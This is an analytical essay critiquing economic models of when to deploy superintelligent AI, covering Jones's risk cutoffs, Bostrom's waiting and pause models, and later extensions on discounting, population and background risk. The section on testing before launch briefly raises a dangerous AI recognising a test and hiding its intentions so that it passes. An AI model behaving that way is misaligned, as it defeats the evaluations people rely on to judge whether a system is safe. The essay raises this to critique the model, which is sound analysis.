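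When AI also lengthens lives, the cutoff depends much less on the value of a year of life, which decided almost everything in the first model. Plausible estimates of that value ran from 4.5 to 15 years' consumption. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, going from the lowest estimate to the highest cuts the growth-only cutoff from 6.3% to 2.1%, but the cutoff with longer lives only falls from 30% to 27%. Curvature also has little effect. If AI halves the death rate but doesn't raise growth, the cutoff is 28% for γ = 1.01, 26% for γ = 2 and 25% for γ = 3.

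Growiec and Prettner write that only unbounded utility could overturn their finding that a planner should be very cautious. That is right if AI's only benefit is higher consumption. But longer lives can also overturn the finding, whatever the value of γ.

### How much longer would lives have to be?

Quite small gains in lifespan are worth as much as enormous gains in consumption. With γ = 2 and no extra growth, raising life expectancy from 100 to 110 years justifies about the same risk as 10% growth does, and raising it to 116 justifies the same risk as infinite consumption. (Both figures come from solving Jones's formula for the death rate.)

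A doubled lifespan is a much bigger assumption than the phrase "halving the death rate" implies. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in Jones's model because the rate is the same at every age, so a 90-year-old can expect to live another 100 years. In rich countries, an adult's yearly risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years, so halving it at every age would give a 68-year-old the risk of a 60-year-old and lengthen life by somewhat less than a decade. If life expectancy in the model rises only from 100 to 110 years, the cutoff with 10% growth is 9%, not 29%. To reach 29%, AI would have to slow or reverse ageing, because curing cancer and heart disease, Jones's examples, would not be enough.

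The 100-year starting point, by contrast, lowers the cutoff. When Jones derives the value of a year of life, the typical person has 40 years left. Starting the second model at 40 years and doubling to 80 raises the cutoff from 29% to 40%, because the same proportional gain arrives sooner and is discounted less. Jones's result is also well below Bostrom's 97% because Jones discounts future years and assumes a much shorter lifespan with AI than Bostrom does.

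### Less discounting

In this model, whether people who care more about the distant future are more cautious about extinction depends on whether AI lengthens lives. Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45% and recomputes the cutoffs for infinite consumption.

| γ | Death rate unchanged: baseline | Less discounting | Death rate halved: baseline | Less discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
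| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

If lifespans stay the same, less discounting lowers the cutoff. It gives more weight to distant years, when people would be rich even at 2% growth, so AI has less to add while extinction has more to destroy. For γ above 1 the cutoff is

δ* = 1/[1 + (γ − 1)v] × 1/[1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r],

which falls to zero as r does. With no discounting at all, even infinite consumption isn't worth the smallest risk.

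If AI halves the death rate, the same reduction in discounting raises the cutoff above 90%. The death rate is part of r, so halving it lowers r by half a percentage point. The cutoff for longer lives is roughly that half point divided by the original r, or 25% when r is 2% and 91% when less discounting lowers r to 0.55%. In the second case, the future is worth 182 years of today's welfare without AI and 2,000 years with it.

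The 91% depends a good deal on the rate Jones chose, which is just above the point where welfare with AI becomes infinite. Zero is already a low value for ρ − b by the standards of this literature, and it gives 52% for γ = 2.

### Longer lives or more people?

One objection is that the high cutoffs may come mostly from the value placed on a larger population and have little to do with people living longer. Jones holds the number of births per person, b, fixed, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster forever, and the planner counts every additional person.

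Jones replies with a different example. N people are born each year, each lives for a fixed number of years, and there is no discounting. Doubling the lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time, but not the number ever born. A utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50% to double the lifespan, and Jones concludes that the fixed birth rate is not important.

The example shows that longer lives can justify a large risk without a permanently growing population, but the fixed birth rate accounts for the gap between 50% and 91%. Suppose that births and deaths are both 1% a year without AI, so that the population is constant. Jones specifies only the difference ρ − b, and this assumption implies a baseline ρ of 2%. If AI then halves the death rate while the *number* of births each year stays the same, the population gradually doubles and then stops growing. With γ = 2 and infinite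 consumption, the cutoffs are as follows.

| Discount rate ρ | Death rate unchanged | Halved, fixed birth rate | Halved, fixed number of births |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9.5% | 20.8% | 18.6% |
| 2% (Jones's baseline) | 7.1% | 30.4% | 22.6% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 52.4% | 28.6% |
| 0.55% (Jones's lower rate) | 3.1% | 91.2% | 34.3% |

As ρ approaches zero, the last column approaches the 50% in Jones's example. So less discounting does make longer lives more valuable, but not enough to make a 90% risk acceptable.

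The objection can also be extended to a case that Jones's reply does not address. If births fell along with deaths, so that the population stayed the same size, r would not change and the cutoff at 10% growth would fall back to 4.9%. A planner who adds up utility across everyone alive is indifferent between one life of 200 years and two consecutive lives of 100, so for this planner longer lives add value only by increasing the number of people alive at once.

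The objection fails completely on a person-affecting view that counts only the people alive at launch and discounts at 1%. The formula depends on ρ and b only through their difference, ρ − b, so Jones's baseline of 1% also describes a world where ρ is 1% and b is zero. With no births, everyone counted is alive at launch, and their cutoff at γ = 2 and 10% growth is still 29.0%, even without population growth. On an impersonal view, the objection is largely right, and the cutoff could be anywhere from 5% to 29% depending on what happens to births.

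### Later versions of the model

Jones seems to have changed the model in response to this problem. Houlden's 2024 summary describes a version that adds up each generation's lifetime utility. People discount their own later years at one rate, and society discounts later generations at another. If people discount their own lives at 1%, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years raises the discounted length of a life from 50 years to 67, and the cutoff for γ above 1 is about 25%. The cutoff is the same for every generation, so giving later generations more weight doesn't raise it. Accordingly, Jones says in his July 2025 slides, which don't include the 90% figures, that people would accept a 25% risk to halve mortality even if the social discount rate fell to zero.

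The cutoffs for growth alone have also fallen. In the San Francisco talk, Jones gives 2% for γ = 2 and 0.5% for γ = 3, compared with 4.9% and 1.9% in the working paper. The new model probably explains the change, since applying Houlden's description with a constant number of births and both discount rates at 1% gives 2.2% and 0.5%. The new model gives more weight to generations born later, who would be well off without AI. For log utility, however, the same calculation gives 57%, while Jones quotes one in three in the talk, a figure that appears to be carried over from the first model. The version matters when quoting these cutoffs, because the older one for γ = 3 is nearly four times the newer.

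### Extinction and ordinary deaths

The longevity result is so strong because the planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of people, since each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. Jones says the cutoffs could be more conservative if the planner followed the common instinct that extinction is worse.

The equivalence holds even for a planner who cares about future generations, again because the birth rate is fixed. In the second model, a population that loses a tenth of its members has a tenth fewer births in every later year and never catches up. If the number of births stayed constant instead, humanity would recover from that loss but not from extinction. At today's death rate and a constant level of utility, a 10% chance of extinction would then be 1.5 times as bad as the death of 10% of people if ρ is 2%, and 2.8 times as bad if ρ is 0.55%.

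Some people think extinction is worse for reasons beyond the number of lives, such as the end of everything humanity has built. One way to represent this is to multiply the loss from extinction in Jones's original model. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, doubling the loss lowers the risk cutoff from 29% to 17% if lifespans also double, and from 4.9% to 2.5% if they don't. The loss has to be multiplied by about eight to bring the cutoff with doubled lifespans down to 4.9%, the original cutoff for growth alone.

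## Bostrom's timing models: when waiting for safer AI is worth the deaths meanwhile

In Jones's second model, society can either launch AI now or never use it. In a February 2026 working paper, Bostrom adds the option of launching later. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime, and a successful launch could have saved many of them. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. The operation could kill the patient today, and a better surgeon may be available next year, but the disease may kill the patient first.

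### Now or never

The simplest case, introduced earlier, does not include the option of waiting. Its cutoff is 97.1% if superintelligence raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, and 33.3% if it adds only 20 years. The 40 years are roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). The 1,400 years come from assuming that superintelligence cures ageing and keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Bostrom also weights years of life by quality. If life after AI is twice as good, the cutoffs rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

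The averages don't show how widely the gains are shared. If only one person in ten received the longer life, the cutoff would still be 77%, and if only one in a hundred did, it would be 25% (both calculated from the same inputs). Everyone else would face the danger without gaining any years.

Discounting at 3% a year also lowers the cutoff, from 97.1% to about 44%, as calculated earlier. Bostrom wrote in reply to a critic that the 97% figure means only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that such a risk is acceptable.

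### The waiting rule

In the timing models, safety work cuts the risk of extinction at launch by a fixed fraction each year. The risk falls at a rate of λ = −ln(1 − yearly safety progress), so progress of 10% a year gives λ ≈ 0.105. The yearly death rate is m0 = 1/40 before launch and m1 = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q0 before launch and q1 after a successful one, and the discount rate is ρ.

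Suppose the risk is now p, and society is deciding whether to wait a little longer. Life after a successful launch is worth C = q1/(m1 + ρ). Per year of waiting, the risk falls by λp, which is worth λpC, and people enjoy ordinary life worth q0. Against this, some people die before the launch and the rest receive its benefits later, so the expected value of launching, (1 − p)C, shrinks at the rate m0 + ρ. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

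λpC + q0 > (m0 + ρ)(1 − p)C.

Solving for p gives the risk at which society should stop waiting:

p* = [(m0 + ρ) − (m1 + ρ) × q0/q1] ÷ (m0 + ρ + λ).

If the initial risk, p0, is at or below p*, society should launch at once. Otherwise it should wait until the risk has fallen to p*, which takes ln(p0/p*)/λ years. This rule is equivalent to the formula in Bostrom's appendix and reproduces the four published waits, which all assume safety progress of 10% a year.

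| Discount rate | Quality of life after AI | Initial risk | Risk at launch (p*) | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Same | 20% | 18.6% | 8.1 months |
| 0% | Same | 50% | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| 3% | Same | 50% | 15.1% | 11.3 years |
| 3% | Twice as good | 50% | 24.7% | 6.7 years |

One published figure does not match the formula. For an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, with no discounting, the paper gives a wait of 14.3 years, the same as for an initial risk of 80%. The formula gives 31.4 years. A commenter on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper recoded the model and found the same error.

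With no safety progress, λ is zero and p* is 97.1%, the now-or-never cutoff. Progress of 10% a year lowers p* to 18.6%, because waiting reduces the danger. For someone who expects steady safety progress, 18.6% is therefore a better guide to the model's recommendation than the well-known 97%.

The recommended dates are less firm than they look. With an initial risk of 20% and 10% progress, life expectancy is 1,120 years if society launches at once and only about ten months more if it waits the optimal 8.1 months. Waiting three years costs about eight years of life expectancy, less than 1%, and lowers the risk at launch to 14.6%. A small reason for caution from outside the model could therefore justify a much longer delay. Waiting matters more when the initial risk is 50%. Launching at once then gives 700 years, and waiting 9.4 years gives 910. (All of these come from the undiscounted formula.)

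A planner who reran the model every year would eventually launch, because the risk falls each time until it reaches p*. The commenter who recoded the model also worried that such a planner would postpone the launch forever, and this could happen in practice. Bostrom notes that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to delay.

### Slow and fast safety progress

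Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. The table shows Bostrom's waits for an initial risk of 50%, without discounting. The values of p* come from the rule.

| Yearly safety progress | Risk at launch allowed by the rule (p*) | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |
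| 99% | 0.5% | 11.9 months |

When safety progress is slow, a year's delay prevents fewer expected deaths from AI than occur from ordinary causes in that year, so society might as well launch. When progress is fast, society should wait for a much lower risk, but it reaches that level quickly. The wait is therefore longest at intermediate rates of progress. For a 50% initial risk, the formula implies that society should launch at once if progress is below 2.3% a year, and the wait peaks at 9.6 years when progress is about 7.6% a year.

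The first half of this pattern depends on the discount rate. At 3%, p* is at most 44% even when progress is close to zero, so a 50% risk is too high for an immediate launch. With progress of 0.1% a year, the recommended wait is 142 years for an initial risk of 50% and 612 years for 80%. Under the model's constant death rate, fewer than 2,000 of the eight billion people alive today would survive 612 years. Since the model counts only those people, a wait that long amounts to never launching.

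Two people who both expect almost no safety progress and a 50% risk could get opposite recommendations. The one who doesn't discount should launch today, while the one who discounts at 3% should effectively never launch.

### Discounting, better lives and curvature

A higher discount rate can delay the launch or bring it forward, depending on whether AI only extends life or also improves it. With 10% progress and a 50% initial risk, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if AI only extends life. If AI also makes life twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years. Discounting reduces the value of extra centuries of life because they are far away, but better living conditions would begin right after launch, and an impatient person doesn't want to postpone them.

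Bostrom attributes the reversal to the size of the improvement in quality, but under the rule it also depends on the rate of safety progress. If life becomes twice as good, discounting brings the launch forward only when safety progress is faster than about 2.4% a year, and still delays it when progress is slower.

There is also a limit to how far a better life after AI can bring the launch forward. Even if that life were infinitely good, p* would rise only to (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + λ), or 34% with 10% progress and 3% discounting. People have to survive the launch to enjoy that life, so they should still wait when waiting improves their overall chances.

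In the next version, each extra year of life is worth less the more years a person has left. It applies the CRRA formula with γ = 0.26 to a person's total remaining life, after adjusting for quality and discounting. Bostrom takes this γ from health economics, where studies typically find that the value of a lifespan rises with its length raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. The rest of the paper uses this setting as standard, along with 3% discounting and a doubled quality of life. With a 50% initial risk and 10% progress, it lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is 20.6%. With a 20% initial risk, society should wait 1.1 years instead of launching immediately.

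This is fairly mild risk aversion. Ignoring discounting, someone with γ = 0.26 would accept a 40% chance of immediate death in return for a doubled remaining lifespan. Bostrom's γ can't be compared with Jones's, even though both use the same formula. Jones's γ sets how quickly extra consumption within a year loses value, while Bostrom's sets how quickly extra years of life lose value. In Jones's model, each extra year at the same consumption adds the same value, apart from discounting. Putting Jones's γ = 2 into Bostrom's formula would make immediate death infinitely bad, so launching today would be wrong however small the risk.

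### Speeding up, then pausing

The models so far assume that superintelligence is ready to launch and that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom's phased model drops both assumptions. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers can study only weaker systems, so safety progress is moderate. Once AGI exists, they can study the real system and use it to help with safety research. Progress then speeds up sharply, but slows again as they run out of easier problems.

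| Phase | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% | – |
| First months with AGI | 0.3 years | 70% | 3% |
| Following year | 1 year | 25% | 12% |
| Next five years | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 37% or 25% |
| After that | Indefinite | 2% | 53% |

(The last column applies the waiting rule to each phase, with 3% discounting and life twice as good, but without the curvature.)

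The risk falls by nearly half in the first 1.3 years after AGI arrives. Waiting then reduces it much more slowly, so the acceptable risk jumps, and this is often a good time to launch. Across eight scenarios and seven initial risk levels, Bostrom finds that society should usually pause for a few months to a few years.

The exact lengths of these pauses mostly reflect the lengths chosen for the phases. In 32 of the 44 cases with a pause, the pause ends after exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, when one phase gives way to the next. The paper gives no evidence that the burst of progress would last 1.3 years instead of six months or four years. The model does support the qualitative point that a pause is most useful while safety work is going unusually well.

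Bostrom then lets society shorten the period before AGI as well. In many cases the best plan is to build AGI as fast as possible and then pause before launching it, a plan the paper calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI would normally arrive in 20 years, safety improves by 10% a year until then, and the initial risk is 20%. If society can't speed up development, the risk falls to 2.4% by the time AGI arrives, and society should launch at once. If it can, it should build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 10.5%.

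Speeding up makes human extinction more than four times as likely in this example, but it is still better for people alive today, because 39% of them would die of ordinary causes during the 20 years and only 3% would during the 1.3 years. A person's chance of living to see a successful launch rises from 59% to 87%. These figures come from the model's death rates and rates of safety progress. The recommendation to speed up therefore relies heavily on counting only existing people.

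The case for launching early depends less on the burst of safety progress than on the deaths that occur during the wait. The burst makes an early launch safer, but if safety instead improved by a steady 10% a year, Bostrom's standard settings would still favour launching after 1.1 years, at a risk of 17.9%.

The speed-up plan also assumes that the burst is just as large when AGI arrives 20 years early. If researchers need those years to develop methods they will later apply to the real system, skipping them would make the pause less productive. The model also leaves out the possibility that a pause is wasted, whereas in Gan's model the value of a month's pause depends on how much of the work during it goes to safety.

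The best pause also depends on the ordinary death rate. If AGI is available now, the initial risk is 80%, and safety improves by 5% a year after the burst, the best pause is 6.3 years. If medicine had already cut the death rate to one in 1,400 a year without superintelligence, the best pause would be 18 years, or 34 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. If near-AGI systems instead made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, it would be 2.6 years.

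### Testing before launch

In practice nobody will know the initial risk, so Bostrom's last model starts with seven equally likely values, from 1% to 99%, and lets society learn from tests. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%, researchers run a test. The system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 90% risk usually fails. After each result, society updates its estimate and decides whether to launch or keep working.

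The best plan now adapts to the results. When AGI is already available and safety progress after the burst is 5% a year, the average wait is 1.4 years if the true initial risk was 1% and 8.9 years if it was 99%.

Testing can either lower or raise the average risk at launch. With AGI five years away and 10% progress, it lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. With AGI available now and 10% progress after the burst, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. The pause shortens in the second case because society can launch early after a run of passed tests, instead of waiting a long time in case the system is dangerous. The lives saved by launching earlier outweigh the slightly higher risk.

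The gain in expected utility is never more than 3.6%. Bostrom attributes this partly to the tests being infrequent and imprecise. But the model also assumes that a more dangerous system is always more likely to fail, which favours testing. A very dangerous system could still pass if it recognised the test and hid its intentions. If every dangerous system did this, passing would be no evidence of safety, and a policy of launching after several passes could be worse than a fixed pause.

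### Whose lives count

The most common objection is that the models ignore future generations. One commenter on Bostrom's post compared this to being willing to kill others to avoid dying, and said that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's future on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is not the one to adopt all things considered, but that its implications are worth working out because it could be part of a more complex view, or one voice in a "moral parliament" of ethical theories. He also pointed out that voters and governments give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now.

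This is a reasonable defence of studying the question, and Bostrom has written about the alternative before. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom recalls Bostrom's earlier claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. But the new paper does not calculate how much its answer depends on whose lives it counts.

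The now-or-never case is easy to extend. Suppose future people's lives are worth F life-years for each person alive today. Suppose also that future people are safe without AI and gain nothing from it. Launching then gives (1 − risk) × (1,400 + F), and not launching gives 40 + F, so the cutoff is

1,360 ÷ (1,400 + F).

If the population stayed at its present size, F would be the number of years humanity lasts after the present generation. The same assumptions also change the best time to launch. The last two columns assume an initial risk of 20%, safety progress of 10% a year and no discounting.

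| Future life-years per living person (F) | Now-or-never cutoff | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.1% | 8 months | 18.6% |
| 1,400 | 48.6% | 7 years | 9.5% |
| 14,000 | 8.8% | 28 years | 1.1% |
| 140,000 | 1.0% | 56 years | 0.06% |

Counting future people has a far larger effect than anything in Bostrom's own sensitivity tests for this case. In the third row, half of the people alive today would die before society launches, though a successful early launch could have saved most of them.

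The result depends on assuming that future people are safe without AI and don't benefit from it. The cutoff rises again if later generations would gain as much as the present one, as the earlier example of doubled lifespans showed. It can also rise if a future without AI is dangerous.

Someone who gives future people even a little weight would also wait longer. The commenter who found the error in the table calculated how long people would wait if they gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls 10% a year, they would wait about 11 years instead of 8 months and still expect to live 1,008 years. By the model's formula, the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%. They could wait this much longer because life expectancy changes little around the optimal date.

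An earlier model shows the effect of the choice even more directly. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which Bostrom lists among the paper's precursors, Binder asks when launching gives humanity the best chance of surviving. If the danger from AI falls at a steady rate λ and humanity's yearly extinction hazard without AI is h, society should launch once the risk has fallen to

h ÷ (h + λ).

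This is the same formula as Bostrom's rule for an infinitely good future, with humanity's extinction hazard in place of an individual's death rate and discount rate. With 10% safety progress and an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, society should launch once the risk falls to about 0.9%. With an individual's death rate of 2.5% and no discounting, the threshold is 19%. The thresholds differ by a factor of about 20 because an individual is much more likely to die in any given year than humanity is to go extinct.

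### Preferences and consent

Some critics object to the models even on behalf of people already alive. Haggstrom argues that the models assume people want only their own well-being. Haggstrom thinks most people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, would reject the question before naming even 1%. Commenters on Bostrom's post made the related point that living people want their children to flourish and the world not to end.

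Bostrom replies that concern for relatives can favor either a later or an earlier launch, since grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and children may want to hurry for their parents' sake. He says the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, but according to the post, that analysis might never get done.

The first reply is fair about living relatives. The second is weaker, because a living person's wish for humanity to continue is one of that person's own preferences, which the formula with F can represent. Without discounting, a person would have to value humanity's survival at 1,320 years of their own life before the now-or-never cutoff fell to 50%, so a modest preference hardly matters. With 3% discounting, it matters much more. Someone who valued humanity's survival as much as their own remaining life would have a cutoff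 of 28% instead of 44%.

How much people care about this is uncertain. One commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked most directly, did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. The commenter argued that concern for one's own life and family could matter more to most people's choices than concern for humanity. Neither the survey nor the models measure the trade-off people would actually make.

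Haggstrom also objects that the paper never mentions what he considers a condition for taking such a risk, consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom replied to a similar complaint on the forum that working out the trade-offs can inform the choice, whoever makes it. That is true, but the models use an average that hides conflicts of interest. With a 50% initial risk, 10% progress and no discounting, the best wait under the waiting rule is about four months for someone with ten years left to live and nearly 13 years for someone with 60 years left.

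Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off would bring the launch forward, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait. It would delay the launch if people who have lived about 70 years have already had a full life, because the young would then have the strongest claim. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that old age seems less worth prolonging mainly because of poor health, which AI might cure.

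### The assumed lifespan

Several commenters called 1,400 years arbitrary, and some thought it far too low. Bostrom agreed it was somewhat arbitrary but said that much longer lives would not always lead to an immediate launch once the model includes discounting and diminishing returns. The waiting rule supports this, since with 10% progress, 3% discounting and life twice as good, an unlimited lifespan raises p* only from 24.7% to 24.9%.

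Overestimating life expectancy after AI changes the result much more than underestimating it. The paper tests a gain of only 20 years in the now-or-never case but not in the timing models. With no discounting, no change in quality, 10% progress and an initial risk of 20%, assuming a life expectancy after AI of 60 years (a 20-year gain) instead of 1,400 lengthens the wait from 8 months to nearly 11 years. If AI doubled the remaining 40 years to 80, the wait would be 7 years. Bostrom's case for a short delay therefore depends on AI extending life by much more than curing a few major diseases would.

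It also depends on such gains being unlikely without superintelligence. One commenter complained that the paper carefully models safety progress but never estimates the chance of a breakthrough in longevity medicine. Bostrom replied that a breakthrough would justify a longer wait, but progress has been slow so far. AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, which Bostrom sees as another reason to pause late instead of early.

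### From the model to a policy

Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey", in which a bold claim attracts attention and a modest one serves as a retreat. Here the bold claim would be that society should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from a person-affecting view. Bostrom states that the analysis supports no particular policy by itself, but the abstract presents the surgery comparison without that caveat, and the choice of whose lives to count can change the best wait from months to decades. The two posted copies of version 1.0 also differ on the main claim, that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. The copy on Bostrom's website calls this clear, while the forum copy calls it only plausible.

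The advice would also be hard to put into practice. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work could move to less careful developers or into secret military projects, computing power could build up and make later progress more abrupt, or a temporary ban could become permanent. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors, because this needs no new enforcement system and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates that any current lead is only a few months. That could cover the first burst of safety work, which lasts about four months in the model, but probably not the 1.3-year pause recommended in many of the scenarios. A developer that followed the advice to speed up could therefore have no time left to pause.

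## What happens without AI: continued growth, continued danger

Bostrom's timing models show how much the case for AI depends on what happens without it. In these models, AI safety improves and people die of ordinary causes while society waits, but nothing else happens. In reality, the economy would also keep growing, and nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens would still be dangerous. Growth without AI lowers the risk cutoff, and these other dangers raise it to the extent that AI would reduce them.

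### Growth that continues anyway

Jones's second model assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI. If we change only that rate and keep 10% growth under AI, no gain in lifespan and an effective discount rate of 2%, Jones's formula gives these risk cutoffs.

| Growth without AI | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| 2% (Jones) | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
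| 4% | 27% | 2.4% | 0.8% |

With γ = 2, assuming 4% growth without AI instead of stagnation divides the cutoff by five, because a growing economy eventually gains most of the welfare that wealth can bring even without AI. With log utility, the baseline matters less because the extra wealth from AI keeps adding welfare.

If AI also halves the death rate, growth without AI hardly matters. With γ = 2, the cutoff is 34% for a stagnant economy and 27% for one growing at 4%. What matters instead is medicine without AI. Jones's 29% assumes that the death rate would stay at 1% forever unless society launches AI. If ordinary medicine would lower it to 0.75%, the cutoff falls to 18%, and if medicine would halve it anyway, the cutoff is 4.3%. (Both figures assume that the improvement comes at once, which exaggerates the effect.)

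In Jones's first model, Houlden's addition of 2% growth outside the AI years cuts the best time to run AI from 37 years to 15 in one case with nearly logarithmic utility. We can see why by deriving the stopping rule again. Write g₀ for growth without AI and ρ for the discount rate. With log utility, the rule v(c) = g/δ becomes

v(c) + g₀/ρ = (g − g₀)/δ.

The right-hand side is smaller because it now counts only the growth AI adds, and the left-hand side is larger because extinction now destroys future growth as well as present consumption. At a 1% hazard and a 2% discount rate, the rule is 6 + log c + 1 = 8, so AI runs for 10 years at a total risk of 9.5%, compared with 40 years and 33% when there was no growth outside the AI years. The one-in-three result therefore no longer holds under the baseline that Jones uses in the second model.

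The discount rate, which drops out of the original rule, now matters. At a 4% discount rate, AI runs for 15 years, and at 1%, society never starts it. The curvature of utility now also affects whether to start. At a 2% discount rate, the highest hazard at which AI is worth starting is 1.14% with log utility, 0.62% with γ = 2 and 0.42% with γ = 3, instead of 1.67% for all three. With γ = 2 and a 1% hazard, society should leave AI off at any discount rate below 7%.

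Houlden also models a pause before society runs AI, during which safety researchers can lower the hazard. In this version AI brings 30% growth, and the economy grows at 2% during the pause. A six-month pause lowers the hazard from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause reduces welfare, because delaying 30% growth loses more welfare than the added safety gains. It helps only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the hazard to 0.9%. But when it helps, the gains can be up to 3.3% of the value of the future, compared with losses of around 0.4% when it doesn't.

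When Houlden lets the planner choose how long to pause, and the hazard falls by 10% a year, the best pauses last 5 and 13 years in the cases that favour waiting. The published table understates the case for pausing because, as Houlden reported in August 2025, the code had missed some of the best solutions. With the corrected code, pausing is worthwhile in some cases where the table showed no pause.

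Population growth is part of the baseline too. Jones lets AI change the death rate but not the birth rate. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) calls this silly, given everything else the model lets AI do, and replaces the birth and death rates with a single population growth rate. With growth of 1% without AI and 2% with it, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% to 52%. If the population wouldn't grow without AI, the acceptable risk would be about 70% (calculated with γ = 2 and a 3% discount rate, which come close to reproducing the 52%).

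harsimony worries that this planner would accept near-certain extinction in return for fast enough population growth, and tries two versions in which extra people count for less as the population gets larger. They give 36% and 8%. The 36% is doubtful, since the formula in the post gives more than 50% at these growth rates. The 8% is easier to interpret. At today's population, extra people add almost nothing in that version, so what remains is roughly the value of wealth alone, and Jones's cutoff for infinite wealth with γ = 2 is 7.1%.

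### Danger that continues anyway

None of these extensions includes other extinction risks in the scenario without AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work starts from those risks, and its claim has changed over several versions.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the early version, which Aschenbrenner (2020) wrote alone. In that version, inventors choose between conventional technology and safety technology. Risk first rises and then falls as society gets richer, so faster growth is dangerous in the short run and safer in the long run. Aschenbrenner also warned in a 2019 draft that catastrophe may be impossible to avert if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research quickly runs into diminishing returns.

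The December 2024 version, written with Trammell, drops the inventors. Technology advances at a given speed, and a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. The model also separates state risk from transition risk. On this basis, Trammell and Aschenbrenner called the trade-off between growth and survival "typically illusory". In the more cautious December 2025 version, they argue that some growth rate minimises total risk, and that the trade-off disappears only below that rate. They say this rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". Unless noted, the derivations and numbers below come from the 2024 model.

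### Why speed shortens exposure

Suppose existing technology carries an extinction hazard of 0.5% a year, and society needs 100 years at today's pace of progress to reach technology that ends the danger. The cumulative hazard is 0.5, so the chance of extinction is 39%. Doubling the pace shortens the wait to 50 years and lowers that chance to 22%.

The hazard doesn't have to be constant. Let δ(A) be the yearly hazard at technology level A. The time society spends near each level is inversely proportional to its speed there, so the cumulative hazard is

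∫ δ(A) ÷ (speed at A) dA.

Doubling the speed of growth halves the time society spends at each level of technology, which halves that level's contribution to total risk, whether the hazard there is high or low. People living through the acceleration might not see this reduction, because if the next technologies are more dangerous than the present ones, going faster brings them forward and raises this year's hazard. But society would have had to pass through those levels anyway.

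Stopping is the worst choice in this setting, because the hazard then stays constant forever and catastrophe becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a shock returning the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower than today's, but humanity would have to face the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end badly.

The argument is almost entirely about dangers people have made. The paper cites an estimate that the probability of human extinction from natural dangers is below one in 870,000 a year. The argument works only if the human-made dangers eventually fade, and so far it gives no reason to think they will.

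### How richer societies could become safer

The planner supplies the reason. Technology A sets the most that society could consume, and society actually consumes a fraction x of it, giving up the rest for safety through spending or through bans on risky technologies. The yearly hazard is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant. In the authors' illustration α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and society consumes the same fraction as before, the hazard doubles. If it consumes the same *amount* as before, x halves, which cuts the hazard to a quarter, and the two changes together leave it at half its old level. The model always has this escape because it assumes that β is greater than α.

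A poor society doesn't give up consumption to reduce risk. Extra consumption is worth a lot to people who have little, and their future is worth less, so the planner sets x at 1 and the hazard rises along with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more. At some point the planner starts to give up consumption, and after that the hazard falls. Economists call this inverted U a Kuznets curve. The best-known example is pollution, which rises in early industrialisation and falls once people are rich enough to care about it. Expected growth also gives the planner more reason to reduce risk now, because it makes the future more valuable.

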